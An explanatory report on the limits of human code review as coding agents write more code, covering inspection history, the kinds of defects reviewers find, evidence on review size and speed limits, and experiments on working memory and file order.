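# The limits of human code review as AI writes more of the code

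## What is code review for, and what does it catch?

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added to the shared code. Programmers have done this in an organised way since the 1970s, and it is now routine at large software companies and in most big open-source projects. For nearly all of that time, people wrote the code and other people reviewed it. Since about 2025, whole changes have also been written by coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit their work with little step-by-step direction. They can produce code faster than a team can read it.

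In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads about code review, then drew on them to build, largely by hand, a theory of how AI agents affect software. Its central claim is that review is the control point, meaning that whether agents make a team's software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises their work. The theory is based on what programmers write about review, not on measurements of what they do, and the paper presents it as something to test.

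### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer who spent exactly 50 complains about a delivery charge. The program checks whether the total is greater than 50, when it should check whether it is at least 50. A programmer corrects the line in a private copy of the code, or describes the complaint to a coding agent, which corrects it. The correction is then submitted for review as a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), which shows the lines added and removed. This PR would show one line replaced, and it may also include a new test for an order of exactly 50 euros.

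Automatic tests then run the changed program on cases with known answers. When the change comes from Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting company GitHub, a person must by default look at it and press a button before the tests start, because the test runs may have access to passwords and other secrets. This delays the agent's feedback on whether its code works. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub announced a setting that lets administrators remove the approval step.

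Next a reviewer reads the changed lines and writes comments beside them. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues) describes an exchange in which the author revises the code or answers the comments, and the reviewer approves the result or asks for more. A human review with at least one written comment is a substantive review, and a human approval with none is a silent approval. The record of a silent approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully for ten minutes or not at all. After approval, someone merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared code, and the company deploys the new version to the servers its customers use. If the change turns out to be wrong, programmers can undo it with a later change, called a revert, but by then some customers have already encountered the fault.

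When a person writes a code change, at least one person has thought about it before review starts, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Approval is also often the last point at which a person can stop the code before customers use it. GitHub's rules partly reflect this. Where a project requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for a change cannot supply one of them, so someone else has to, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. However, GitHub now has an option, off by default, to count an approval from its AI reviewer toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

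It is hard to establish how often a person looks at the code, even for public projects. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. The data cannot settle whether that developer should count as the author, in which case nobody independent reviewed those changes, or as a reviewer, in which case agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code.

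*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined repositories that receive both human-written and agent-written pull requests. About 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review, and 58% of those had only comments or approval from a language model. People sometimes read code without leaving a record, so they probably looked at somewhat more of it than these figures show.

### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

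Code review was much more laborious when it began than it is now. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure used at IBM, called inspection. A good team had four people: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who ran the inspection. Each member first studied the material alone. The team then met for no more than two hours at a time and went through every instruction at least once while one of them, usually the coder, explained the logic aloud.

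The meeting's only purpose was to find errors. The moderator recorded each one with its type and severity and kept the group from looking for solutions. Afterwards the coder fixed the errors, and the moderator checked that every one was resolved. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the whole team inspected all of it again. For systems programming, such as work on operating systems, the full cycle took about 90 to 100 person-hours.

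Fagan measured an inspection's success by the share of the errors present that it found, also called its yield. A team that knows its usual yield can estimate how many errors an inspection missed. If the yield is usually 50% and an inspection finds ten errors, about ten more probably remain. In one systems project, inspections of the design and code together found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. In a 4,439-statement business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors, and later testing found the rest.

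Fagan cautioned that his IBM data might not represent every situation. The totals also include only errors that someone eventually found, so the true yields may have been lower. Even by these figures, a procedure that took four people several days missed between a fifth and a third of the known errors.

Few companies kept up formal inspections. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, blame the hours that inspections took and the difficulty of scheduling the meetings. Open-source programmers had meanwhile settled on a less demanding process. A programmer emailed a change to the project's mailing list, people who knew that part of the code replied with objections, the programmer revised it, and the change went into the shared code. Rigby and colleagues studied the review policies of 25 projects and the archives of six, including Linux and Apache.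 Reviewers there wanted small, complete changes that dealt with one problem each. Some projects let trusted programmers add code before it was reviewed. Under one rule at Apache and Subversion, a core developer could post a change with a deadline, and the change was accepted if nobody objected by then.

Companies also moved to less formal review. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, define modern code review as review that is informal, uses a software tool and happens regularly. The pull request is a familiar form of it. Modern review requires no meetings or assigned roles, one reviewer may be enough, and that reviewer decides how thoroughly to check the fixes. Those checks matter because a good comment does not guarantee a good fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that an author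 may fix only part of the problem, and that a later change may reverse a fix that worked.

### What reviewers find

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the defects that reviewers found by type, whereas earlier research had mostly counted them. Mäntylä sat in on nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering-design software, recorded the discussions and listed 388 defects. The study added 371 more from 23 student reviews of short Java programs.

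Mäntylä and Lassenius used "defect" to mean anything the reviewers agreed fell short of good quality, which is broader than the ordinary sense of a fault in the code. They sorted their findings into two main classes. A functional defect may make the program fail when it runs. An evolvability defect makes the code harder to understand or change, or more prone to errors later. The wrong comparison in the delivery example is a functional defect. If the figure 50 also appeared in six files when one named setting would do, that would be an evolvability defect. The shop would still work, but the next person to raise the threshold might miss a file.

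Overall, 75% of the defects did not affect the program's visible behaviour. Functional defects made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students, and the remainder included some false alarms. Of the company's evolvability defects, about a tenth were in layout, a third in names, comments and similar documentation, and 55% in structure, such as duplicated code or a function in the wrong place.

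The developers had tested the code before review, so many functional defects were already gone. In an earlier study that Mäntylä and Lassenius used for comparison, the code had passed only minimal tests, and functional defects made up a larger share of what reviewers found. The 75% figure therefore applies to review done after testing, which is how most teams use it. Mäntylä classed doubtful defects as functional, so the figure is, if anything, too low for code of this kind.

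One company and a class of students are a narrow sample, but other studies have found similar proportions. An earlier industrial study by Siy and Votta classed only 18% of review findings as functional. Beller and colleagues later classified more than 1,400 changes that reviewers had prompted in two open-source projects, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 75% concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function.

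Mäntylä and Lassenius report that studies comparing code review with testing found no consistent difference between the two when counting only functional defects. Review also finds problems with code structure, which can slow later work. They cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing but differed in the quality of their structure. Programmers took 28% longer to add a feature to the worse one and 36% longer to fix errors in it. Fixing structural problems is mostly a waste of time if nobody will work on the program again.

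*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) describes a survey in which programmers rated comments on functional defects among the most useful and comments on documentation and layout among the less useful. They also ranked suggestions of a different approach near the top, although Mäntylä and Lassenius would classify those as evolvability issues.

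### Understanding the change

Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers during reviews, sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, more than chose any other reason. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% proposed improvements to code that already worked. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic errors, typically small ones such as an overlooked corner case, and only five were about security.

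These percentages describe what people discussed in reviews, not the faults they found. The sample included code authors' replies and covered only discussions with at least two comments, so a lone remark that an author acted on without replying would not appear. The interviews are consistent with the percentages, though, as some developers complained that colleagues commented on formatting and missed real mistakes.

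Bacchelli and Bird favour the explanation that understanding a change is the hardest part of reviewing it. Questions and answers about what the code did and why were the second most common kind of comment. Surveyed programmers said finding defects required the most understanding of any purpose of review, followed by proposing alternative solutions. About 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more specific.

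The delivery example shows why. Anyone can see that the new line is tidy, but to know whether it is right, the reviewer has to know what the shop promised its customers and whether the invoice page makes its own comparison. Neither fact appears in the lines shown for review. A reviewer who doesn't know these things can still comment on a variable's name. Reading speed also limits review, even for people who know the code well.

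Review at Microsoft also had benefits that defect counts don't measure. All but one of the people interviewed mentioned learning. They said that authors pick up better techniques and reviewers find out how other parts of the system work. Some authors added a whole team as optional reviewers so that everyone would hear about the change. Managers liked having a second person who knew each piece of code, a benefit that a team may lose if people stop reading the code. Research software engineers, who write programs for scientists, also value review for more than catching bugs. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 62% of respondents strongly agreed that review makes code easier to maintain, and 41% strongly agreed that it reduces bugs.

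Human review was therefore never a complete filter for bugs, even when people wrote all the code and, in Fagan's case, spent days on a single inspection. Bacchelli and Bird warned that relying on it for quality assurance "may be fraught". Their warning was about ordinary mistakes by colleagues who wanted their code to work. Neither they nor Mäntylä and Lassenius studied code written to deceive a reviewer. A fair comparison between human review and any replacement has to start from the share of bugs that reviewers catch. It also has to count the clearer code and the second person who understands it, because a tool could match human reviewers at catching bugs without providing these benefits.

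## How much code can a person review before defects slip through?

Reviewers are often advised to read no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, go no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. These figures come from a study that ended in May 2006 at Cisco, the network-equipment company. Smart Bear Software, which sold a code review tool, ran the study and published the results.

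### The Cisco study

The study followed fifty developers on three continents who worked on MeetingPlace, Cisco's system for audio and video meetings. For ten months they reviewed every change before adding it to the shared code. They used Smart Bear's program Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side and recorded how many lines each review covered and how long it took. Smart Bear's summary of the study, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average review was therefore 1,280 lines, over three times the largest size Smart Bear later recommended, so the data must include some very large changes.

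The full account is a chapter of *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book by Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the chapter defines a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name counted as much as a fix for a crash. Conley also reports that the analysts did not fully trust developers' defect logs, so they drew 300 of the reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. The findings about defects come from those 300 reviews. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of them, and the average defect density was 32 per 1,000 lines reviewed.

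Reviewers often found several times as many defects per line as average in reviews of fewer than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the maximum. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour also found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 found fewer than average in 87% of cases. Reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour, which is how Smart Bear got its one-hour limit. It added that many other studies supported that limit and that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

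Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that this was a study of "lightweight code review using our tool", and the company later used a Cisco manager's praise for the product on its website. Conley expected a sales pitch and was pleasantly surprised by how the analysts handled the data. He was less convinced by their comparison with older methods. Smart Bear claimed that Cisco's developers found defects seven times faster than the average in four studies of traditional review, but there was no control group because nobody had done traditional reviews of the same software.

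### What a falling density means

Smart Bear measured a review's effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found divided by the number of lines reviewed. If two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects did the better job. Dividing by the number of lines allows reviews of different code to be compared, but the comparison is fair only if each piece of code started with the same number of defects per line. Even then, a lower density does not mean that the reviewer read less well.

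Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour and always stops after one hour. On a 200-line change, 15 defects make a density of 75 per 1,000 lines. On a 1,000-line change, the same 15 make a density of 15. The density has dropped by four fifths, although the reviewer is exactly as good at finding defects as before. What happened to the yield depends on how many defects were present:

| | 200 lines | 1,000 lines, same true density | 1,000 lines, lower true density |
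|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Defects found in one hour | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Density found, per 1,000 lines | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| Yield | 100% | 20% | 100% |

If the larger change has as many defects per line as the smaller one, the review misses 60 of its 75 defects and the yield falls from 100% to 20%. If the larger change has only 15 defects, the review misses none. The review finds 15 defects in both cases, so a chart of the density of defects found against change size would look the same.

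A size limit on changes helps a reviewer of this kind only if it leads the reviewer to spend more time reading. If the faulty 1,000-line change in the example is split into five changes of 200 lines, the reviewer finds all 75 defects by spending an hour on each, but still finds only 15 in total by spending 12 minutes on each.

Cisco's reviewers seem to have behaved somewhat like the one in the example. Smart Bear told readers to expect about 15 defects an hour, and Conley reports that 94% of the reviews, whatever their size, found fewer than 20 an hour. The chapter concluded that the hourly rate was constant, but that cannot be true of individual reviews because most found nothing. The figure of 15 is better understood as typical of reviews that found defects.

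A steady hourly rate would also explain why 450 lines an hour looked like a turning point. Density is the number of defects found per 1,000 lines read. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour while reading 450 lines an hour has a density of 33, almost exactly the average that Smart Bear measured. Anyone who finds defects at that pace but reads faster will score below average. Reviewers miss more defects per line as they read faster, but the change need not be sudden at 450 lines an hour.

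Arithmetic also partly explains the high defect densities of small reviews. One defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 defects per thousand lines, and the only lower density possible is zero. Small changes will therefore produce many of the highest densities and many of the zeros, even if their reviewers are no more careful than anyone else.

### The older inspection data

Limits on size and speed existed long before the Cisco study. Cohen's book notes that Fagan's inspection procedure from the 1970s covered up to 250 lines. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington course slide, gives a speed of 90 to 125 statements an hour for the inspection meeting and 125 for individual preparation. At that pace, 500 statements can take 40 person-hours, and a million lines would take about 40 person-years. These speeds are roughly a quarter to a third of what Smart Bear later allowed, although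 the comparison is inexact because a statement can run over several lines.

Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, collected results from several code inspection studies because he wanted people to check spreadsheets the same way. Among these studies, errors found per line fell most steeply with reading speed in Russell (1991), *Experience with inspection in ultralarge-scale development*, which covers inspections of 2.5 million lines at the telecommunications company Bell-Northern Research. By Panko's account, inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750, a 78% drop between the slowest rate and one five times as fast.

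Multiplying each percentage by its speed gives about 5.6, 6.8 and 6 errors found per hour, figures Panko does not report. Bell-Northern's inspectors found roughly the same number of errors each hour however fast they went, so those who covered more lines found fewer per line. This matches the pattern at Cisco nearly two decades later, and it is what one would expect if finding each defect takes a certain amount of attention.

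Other figures in the compilation also show that slower inspections found more errors. Weller compared teams whose members prepared at under 200 lines an hour with faster teams. Teams of three found errors in 2.4% of lines at the slower speed and 1.2% at the faster one, and for teams of four the figures were 3.1% and 2.5%. Ebenau and Strauss gave no exact speeds, but reported 2.0% for inspections they considered unhurried and 1.3% for hasty ones. As Panko describes these studies, none of the researchers assigned the speeds at random.

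Panko also lists results from Basili and Perricone as evidence on review speed, with errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour, 1.2% at 150 and 0.6% at 200. This appears to be a mistake. Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied how the errors recorded during the development of satellite software related to the size and complexity of its modules, the separate parts of the program. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, tabulates their data. Modules of up to 50 lines had 16 errors per 1,000 lines, those of 101 to 150 lines had 12.4, and the largest had 6.4. Panko's figures are nearly the same, but are listed by lines per hour instead of lines per module.

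The errors in the original result came from the project's records of changes made during development, not from timed inspections, and larger modules still had fewer errors per line. Larger pieces of code may therefore actually contain fewer errors per line, as in the last column of the table above. The evidence is thin, since 258 of the 370 modules were in the smallest group and only three were in the largest, and a module is not the same as a change submitted for review. But it is enough to show that nobody can assume the true density of errors is equal across sizes.

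### Other reasons for a low density

How much code a person can review well depends on the kind of change. Renaming a function used in 300 places changes hundreds of lines but leaves almost nothing to find, so a reviewer can read them quickly without missing much. A 40-line change to the way a bank rounds interest may deserve an hour. If many of the large, fast reviews at Cisco were of changes like the renaming, they would have had low defect densities even with perfect reviewers. The material can also affect defect density in inspections of other documents. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at JPL, the NASA laboratory that builds planetary spacecraft. Inspectors there found significantly more defects in descriptions of what the software should do than in later documents, and the density fell exponentially as the work approached the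 code.

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and the defect density in those reviews was never above 30. Smart Bear attributed this to authors noticing their own mistakes while writing the notes. It examined 300 of these reviews and found many cases in which reviewers argued with the notes or raised problems elsewhere in the code. Conley suspected that the notes made reviewers less critical, and wanted to know how often they had found defects in lines the author had explained, which the chapter does not report. Careful programmers may also be more likely to write notes. If Conley is right, the low density reflects a lower yield, whereas under the other two explanations the code had fewer defects to find.

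Cause and effect may also run the other way, because finding defects takes time. Suppose a reviewer always reads at 600 lines an hour and needs two minutes to write up each defect. A clean 300-line change takes half an hour. A 300-line change with 15 defects found takes an hour, so the tool records a review rate of 300 lines an hour. The slow review has a density of 50 defects per thousand lines and the fast one has zero, so slow reading appears to have uncovered the defects, when writing them up actually slowed the review. Some of the association between speed and density in all these studies probably arises this way, though the studies do not show how much.

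### One reviewer, two or four

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by randomly assigning a review method to each piece of code. This should spread hard and easy code, and good and bad authors, fairly evenly among the methods. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) did this in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, with a team at the telecommunications company Lucent that was writing software tools for a telephone switch. The experiment lasted 18 months and covered 88 inspections.

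Whenever a piece of code was ready, usually about 300 lines, one of the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect it and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. If there were two teams, he also randomly chose whether the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. The reviewers were picked at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

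Single reviewers found fewer defects per line than pairs, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two pairs working separately did no better than one team of four, and two people working separately did no better than one pair. Having the code's author fix defects between inspections by two pairs produced no clear gain, and the typical wait from the request to the end of the meeting rose from about 10 working days to 20. Porter and colleagues suggested that companies could cut their usual team from four reviewers to two without losing effectiveness.

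The researchers were unsure why teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. Individual reviewers prepared equally well in both. Duplicated effort was not the reason, because in the typical inspection no two reviewers found the same defect before the meeting. One possible explanation is that teams of four, which rejected more of the reported problems at their meetings, rejected some real defects. Another is that the code had few defects left to find.

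The experiment was small for such a general recommendation. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, and the researchers stopped using lone reviewers after seven inspections because the results were too poor to risk on a real product. In Weller's data, teams of four found more defects than teams of three, but Weller did not assign team sizes at random, so the Lucent result deserves more weight on this question. Neither study provides evidence that one reviewer, the usual number for a pull request in many teams, is as good as two.

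Porter and colleagues did not vary the amount of code or the reading speed. Lucent's custom was to spend up to two hours preparing to inspect 300 lines, and reviewers generally kept to it. The best-designed experiment in this group therefore does not directly test the limits that reviewers quote most often.

It does offer a stricter count of defects. Only 18% of the issues raised at the meetings led to changes that corrected design or requirements faults or improved efficiency. Another 60% led to changes in readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. Cisco would have counted the 78% that led to any change as defects. If Cisco's reviews had a similar mix, about three or four of the 15 defects an hour were of the more serious kind.

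### Estimating what reviewers missed

Porter and colleagues wanted to measure yield but couldn't, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. They considered capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds ten defects and another finds eight, including four of the same ones, the second reviewer has found 40% of the first one's defects. Assuming the second reviewer also found about 40% of all the defects, the code contains roughly 20. The method needs some overlap between reviewers, but reviewers at Lucent often found entirely different defects, so the researchers abandoned it.

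Another way is to wait and count the defects that turn up later, as Fagan did. This can take months or years, and it can be hard to tell an old mistake from a new customer request. Porter and colleagues instead used the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, assuming that each piece of code was equally faulty. That assumption was rough, since the typical density fell from 18 true defects per 1,000 lines in the first phase of the project to 10 afterwards. One likely reason, unrelated to the quality of the reviews, is that programmers could test the later code more thoroughly before inspection.

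Researchers can avoid the problem by planting known errors. Panko describes an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individual reviewers found 23% of the planted errors, teams of three found 44% on average, and the best team found 63%. These percentages are exact for the planted errors, but those may be easier or harder to spot than the ones programmers make by accident.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) has the most useful data on reading speed. The data come from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their time and every defect they find, including those found after review, when they compile and test the program. Kemerer and Paulk used these logs to estimate the review yield for each program, which is the share of defects caught in review. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one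 of 246.

For each set, the researchers used regression to estimate how yield changed with review rate while holding other measured factors constant. They also used mixed models, which can allow for some programmers being consistently better than others. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects even after the researchers accounted for the programmers' ability and other aspects of how they worked. Reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

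This is stronger evidence than a chart of density, because it measures yield and accounts for differences between programmers. Controlling for ability was important. In the dissertation *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) analyzed related classroom data from working professionals and found that ability and program size affected quality, while years of experience and programming language made no significant difference.

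The main weakness here is that the programmers reviewed their own work. They already knew what the code was meant to do, which reviewers of other people's changes find hardest to work out, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast for someone new to the code. The review speeds also weren't assigned at random, and time spent writing up defects could still make reviews that found many of them look slow. Even at the recommended speed, reviewers may have missed close to half the defects. Limiting speed can reduce the number that slip through, but reviewers didn't catch every defect at any speed in these data.

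### Which limits hold up

The advice to read slowly has the best support. People who read more slowly found more defects per line, or a larger share of the defects present, at Cisco, at Bell-Northern, in Weller's teams and in the programs that Kemerer and Paulk studied. The exact speed to recommend is less certain. Kemerer and Paulk's results support 200 lines an hour or less. Smart Bear's upper limit of 500 is more than twice as fast, and the evidence for it is a chart of defect density.

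The results at NASA were more mixed. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, gathered data on 2,529 inspections of code and other documents to check whether the agency's guidelines from the early 1990s still worked. Before 1995, inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages an hour found 15.6 defects on average, against 7.4 for the rest. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 23 of the later inspections followed the guideline, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

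In the combined data, inspections that kept to the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of staff time. At Bell-Northern, the hourly figure hardly changed. The difference suggests that slowing down further brings diminishing gains. Shull and Seaman also plotted the number of defects against each guideline to look for natural cut-off points, but mostly found no obvious ones. No published figure can settle how many extra defects are worth another hour of staff time, so a team has to decide that when it chooses a speed.

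The size limit of 200 to 400 lines is a rule of thumb. Panko was surprised to find that no experiment had systematically varied the amount of code. The closest evidence he cites is a report by Barnard and Price that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller. The limit is still useful in practice, because reviewers rarely spend five times as long on a change that is five times as big, and a small change is easier to hold in mind. But a rule about size alone ignores reading speed. It would allow 400 lines read in ten minutes and forbid 600 lines read over three hours, even though the 600 lines will get a better review.

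Many programmers would accept much larger changes anyway. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) surveyed 75 people from companies and open-source projects, most of whom had reviewed code for over five years. Their median limit for an acceptable review was 800 lines. That would take four hours at 200 lines an hour and just over an hour and a half at 500, so reading that much in one sitting would break at least one of Smart Bear's limits. The survey did not measure how many defects reviewers find in changes of that size.

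The limit of 60 to 90 minutes has the weakest support of the three in these studies. Smart Bear calculated it largely from its other two limits. Its book also claims that detection rates plummet after that time, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that reviewers found defects at a constant hourly rate. NASA's guideline allowed inspection meetings of up to two hours, but Shull and Seaman found that teams caught an average of 23.6 defects in longer meetings, compared with 7.1 in meetings within the limit. Teams also caught more defects per page in the longer meetings, though fewer per hour of staff time. This doesn't show that people stay alert for two hours, because only 36 meetings ran over the limit, some may have been several sessions added together, and teams may have met for longer because the material was worse. To find out when a reviewer's attention starts to fail, researchers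 would have to follow the same person through a single review and record when they found or missed each defect, which none of these studies did.

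## Why do reviewers miss defects as a review goes on?

To judge a change, reviewers have to compare what the new code does with what it should do and with what the rest of the program expects. Often only part of this information is on the screen, and the rest may be in the description of the change, in another file or in the reviewer's memory. Reviewers miss a defect when they don't make the comparison, or make it without a detail they need.

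*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which reviewers tended to read the whole program before studying individual lines. Those who hurried this first pass took longer to find the defects. The first pass gives reviewers a rough model of the program, which helps them notice odd lines. Reviewers who know the files start with part of that model. Di Biase and colleagues also cite work at Microsoft by Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in which developers who had previously changed the files under review made a higher proportion of useful comments.

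While reading, people keep details in working memory, the short-term store that also holds the carried digits when someone adds large numbers in their head. It has room for only a few separate items, but an experienced programmer who recognises a pattern can remember several lines as one item. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested how much this limit matters in code review in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*.

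### A defect in two files

Some defects are visible in a single line. Others only show up, or are much easier to find, when the reviewer combines knowledge of several parts of the code. Baum and colleagues call these delocalized defects. One that they planted in their experiment involved a table whose columns the user can rearrange. In simplified form, the file that manages the table's data contains this:

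```java
void columnMoved(int from, int to) {
    Column moved = columns.remove(from);
    columns.add(to, moved);
}
```

The file that draws the table on the screen contains this:

```java
data.columnMoved(event.getToIndex(), event.getFromIndex());
```

The first file takes the column's old position and then its new one, but the second file passes the new position first. Both positions are whole numbers, so the automatic check for values of the wrong kind finds no problem, and each file looks fine by itself.

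Suppose the columns are Size, Type, Date and Owner, and the program moves Size to third place. The headings on the screen now run Type, Date, Size, Owner. But in the data, Date has moved to first place, giving Date, Size, Type, Owner, so three of the four columns have the wrong heading. A quick test could easily miss this, because if the tester moves a column by just one place, the two neighbours swap whichever of them moves. To catch the defect by reading, the reviewer has to remember the order of two words from one file while looking at another, or be suspicious enough to go back and check.

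### Memory, size and speed

Baum and colleagues recruited 50 people, nearly all of them professional programmers, to review three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The first change showed 31 lines and had three defects. The other two, which came in random order, showed 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine. The researchers had planted most of the defects themselves, so they could measure directly what share of the defects reviewers found. Afterwards, 45 of the participants took a memory test that involved remembering letters while doing sums.

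Scores on the memory test had almost no relation to the total number of defects a person found, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation. The correlation was 0.24 for delocalized defects and about zero for the rest. A good memory seemed necessary for finding many delocalized defects but not sufficient, since some people with high scores found few. The time people spent was a better predictor, with each extra 15 minutes associated with about one more defect found. The participants did better on the memory test than people in earlier studies, and some scored close to the maximum, so the experiment may understate the importance of memory.

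Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the two larger ones. Some of that gap may be because the defects in the larger changes were harder to find. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at swapped values like the ones in the example. The small change had one such defect, and 38 of the 50 reviewers found it. The 490-line change had two. Of the 25 people who reviewed that change before the other large one, nine found the first swap and eight found the second. The chance of finding this kind of mistake fell from about three in four to about one in three.

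Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded reviewers or whether reviewers simply put in less effort than those changes needed. If the larger changes had overloaded reviewers' memories, the increase in size should have affected people with low memory scores most, but the researchers found no sign of this.

Participants' average times suggest that speed was part of the reason. They took about eight and a half minutes to review the 31 lines, or roughly 220 lines an hour. They took about 24 minutes to review the 490 lines, or more than 1,200 lines an hour, which is far above the usual limits. Some of that speed was reasonable because much of the code had only been moved. But a reviewer going that fast has little time to check the order of values in each call. The small change always came first, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of size from the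 effect of task order.

### Files further down the list

GitHub and the review tool Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically. In slides summarising earlier observations, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. A file's name can therefore affect when reviewers read it, even though the name has nothing to do with how likely the file is to contain a defect.

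In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects reviewers' chances of finding a defect in it. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They randomly assigned each person one of two versions, which differed only in the order of the two faulty files.

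One defect resembled the free-delivery mistake described earlier. A comment in the code promised a discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the program checked for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 didn't get it. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the mistake. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds. Odds are the ratio of people who found the defect to people who missed it, so this doesn't mean the chance of finding it fell by 64%.

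The other defect was a missing instruction in a list of shipping rates, which made the program continue from the British rate to the default one and charge too much. Of the reviewers, 52% found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. The experiment therefore shows a clear effect only for the discount mistake. The results may differ because reviewers could spot that mistake only by comparing the code with the comment above it, whereas the missing instruction broke an obvious pattern, but two defects are too few to test this explanation.

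Fregnan and colleagues also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This difference alone may explain the result, without any decline in concentration, because reviewers who spend less time on a file are less likely to find its defects. The measurement is imperfect because the first file is already on the screen while a reviewer is settling in. When asked about each defect, about three quarters of participants said its position had made no difference to them.

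The same pattern appears in ordinary reviews. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. People had commented on 26,685 of them. Files near the end of a change got fewer comments than files near the start, even after the researchers allowed for how many lines had changed, how many people commented and whether the file contained tests. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2, and comments are only a rough guide to how carefully someone has read.

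In a much larger study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for a link between a file's position and missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. They studied files that someone changed again later. They counted the earlier review as having missed a bug if the next pull request to touch the file changed it in a commit described with a word such as "fix" or "error". By this measure, 56.7% of the files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth.

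Buggy files were on average in position 8.95 and the others in position 8.58, a gap of less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. With so many files, even a gap that small is statistically significant. Position may not be the cause. Only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison is partly between large changes and small ones. Alphabetical order also tends to put certain kinds of file, such as tests, late in the list. The measure of missed bugs is rough too, because the later fix may correct a mistake introduced after the first review. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is much smaller but provides better evidence that position affects what people find, because they planted the defects and moved the same files to different positions.

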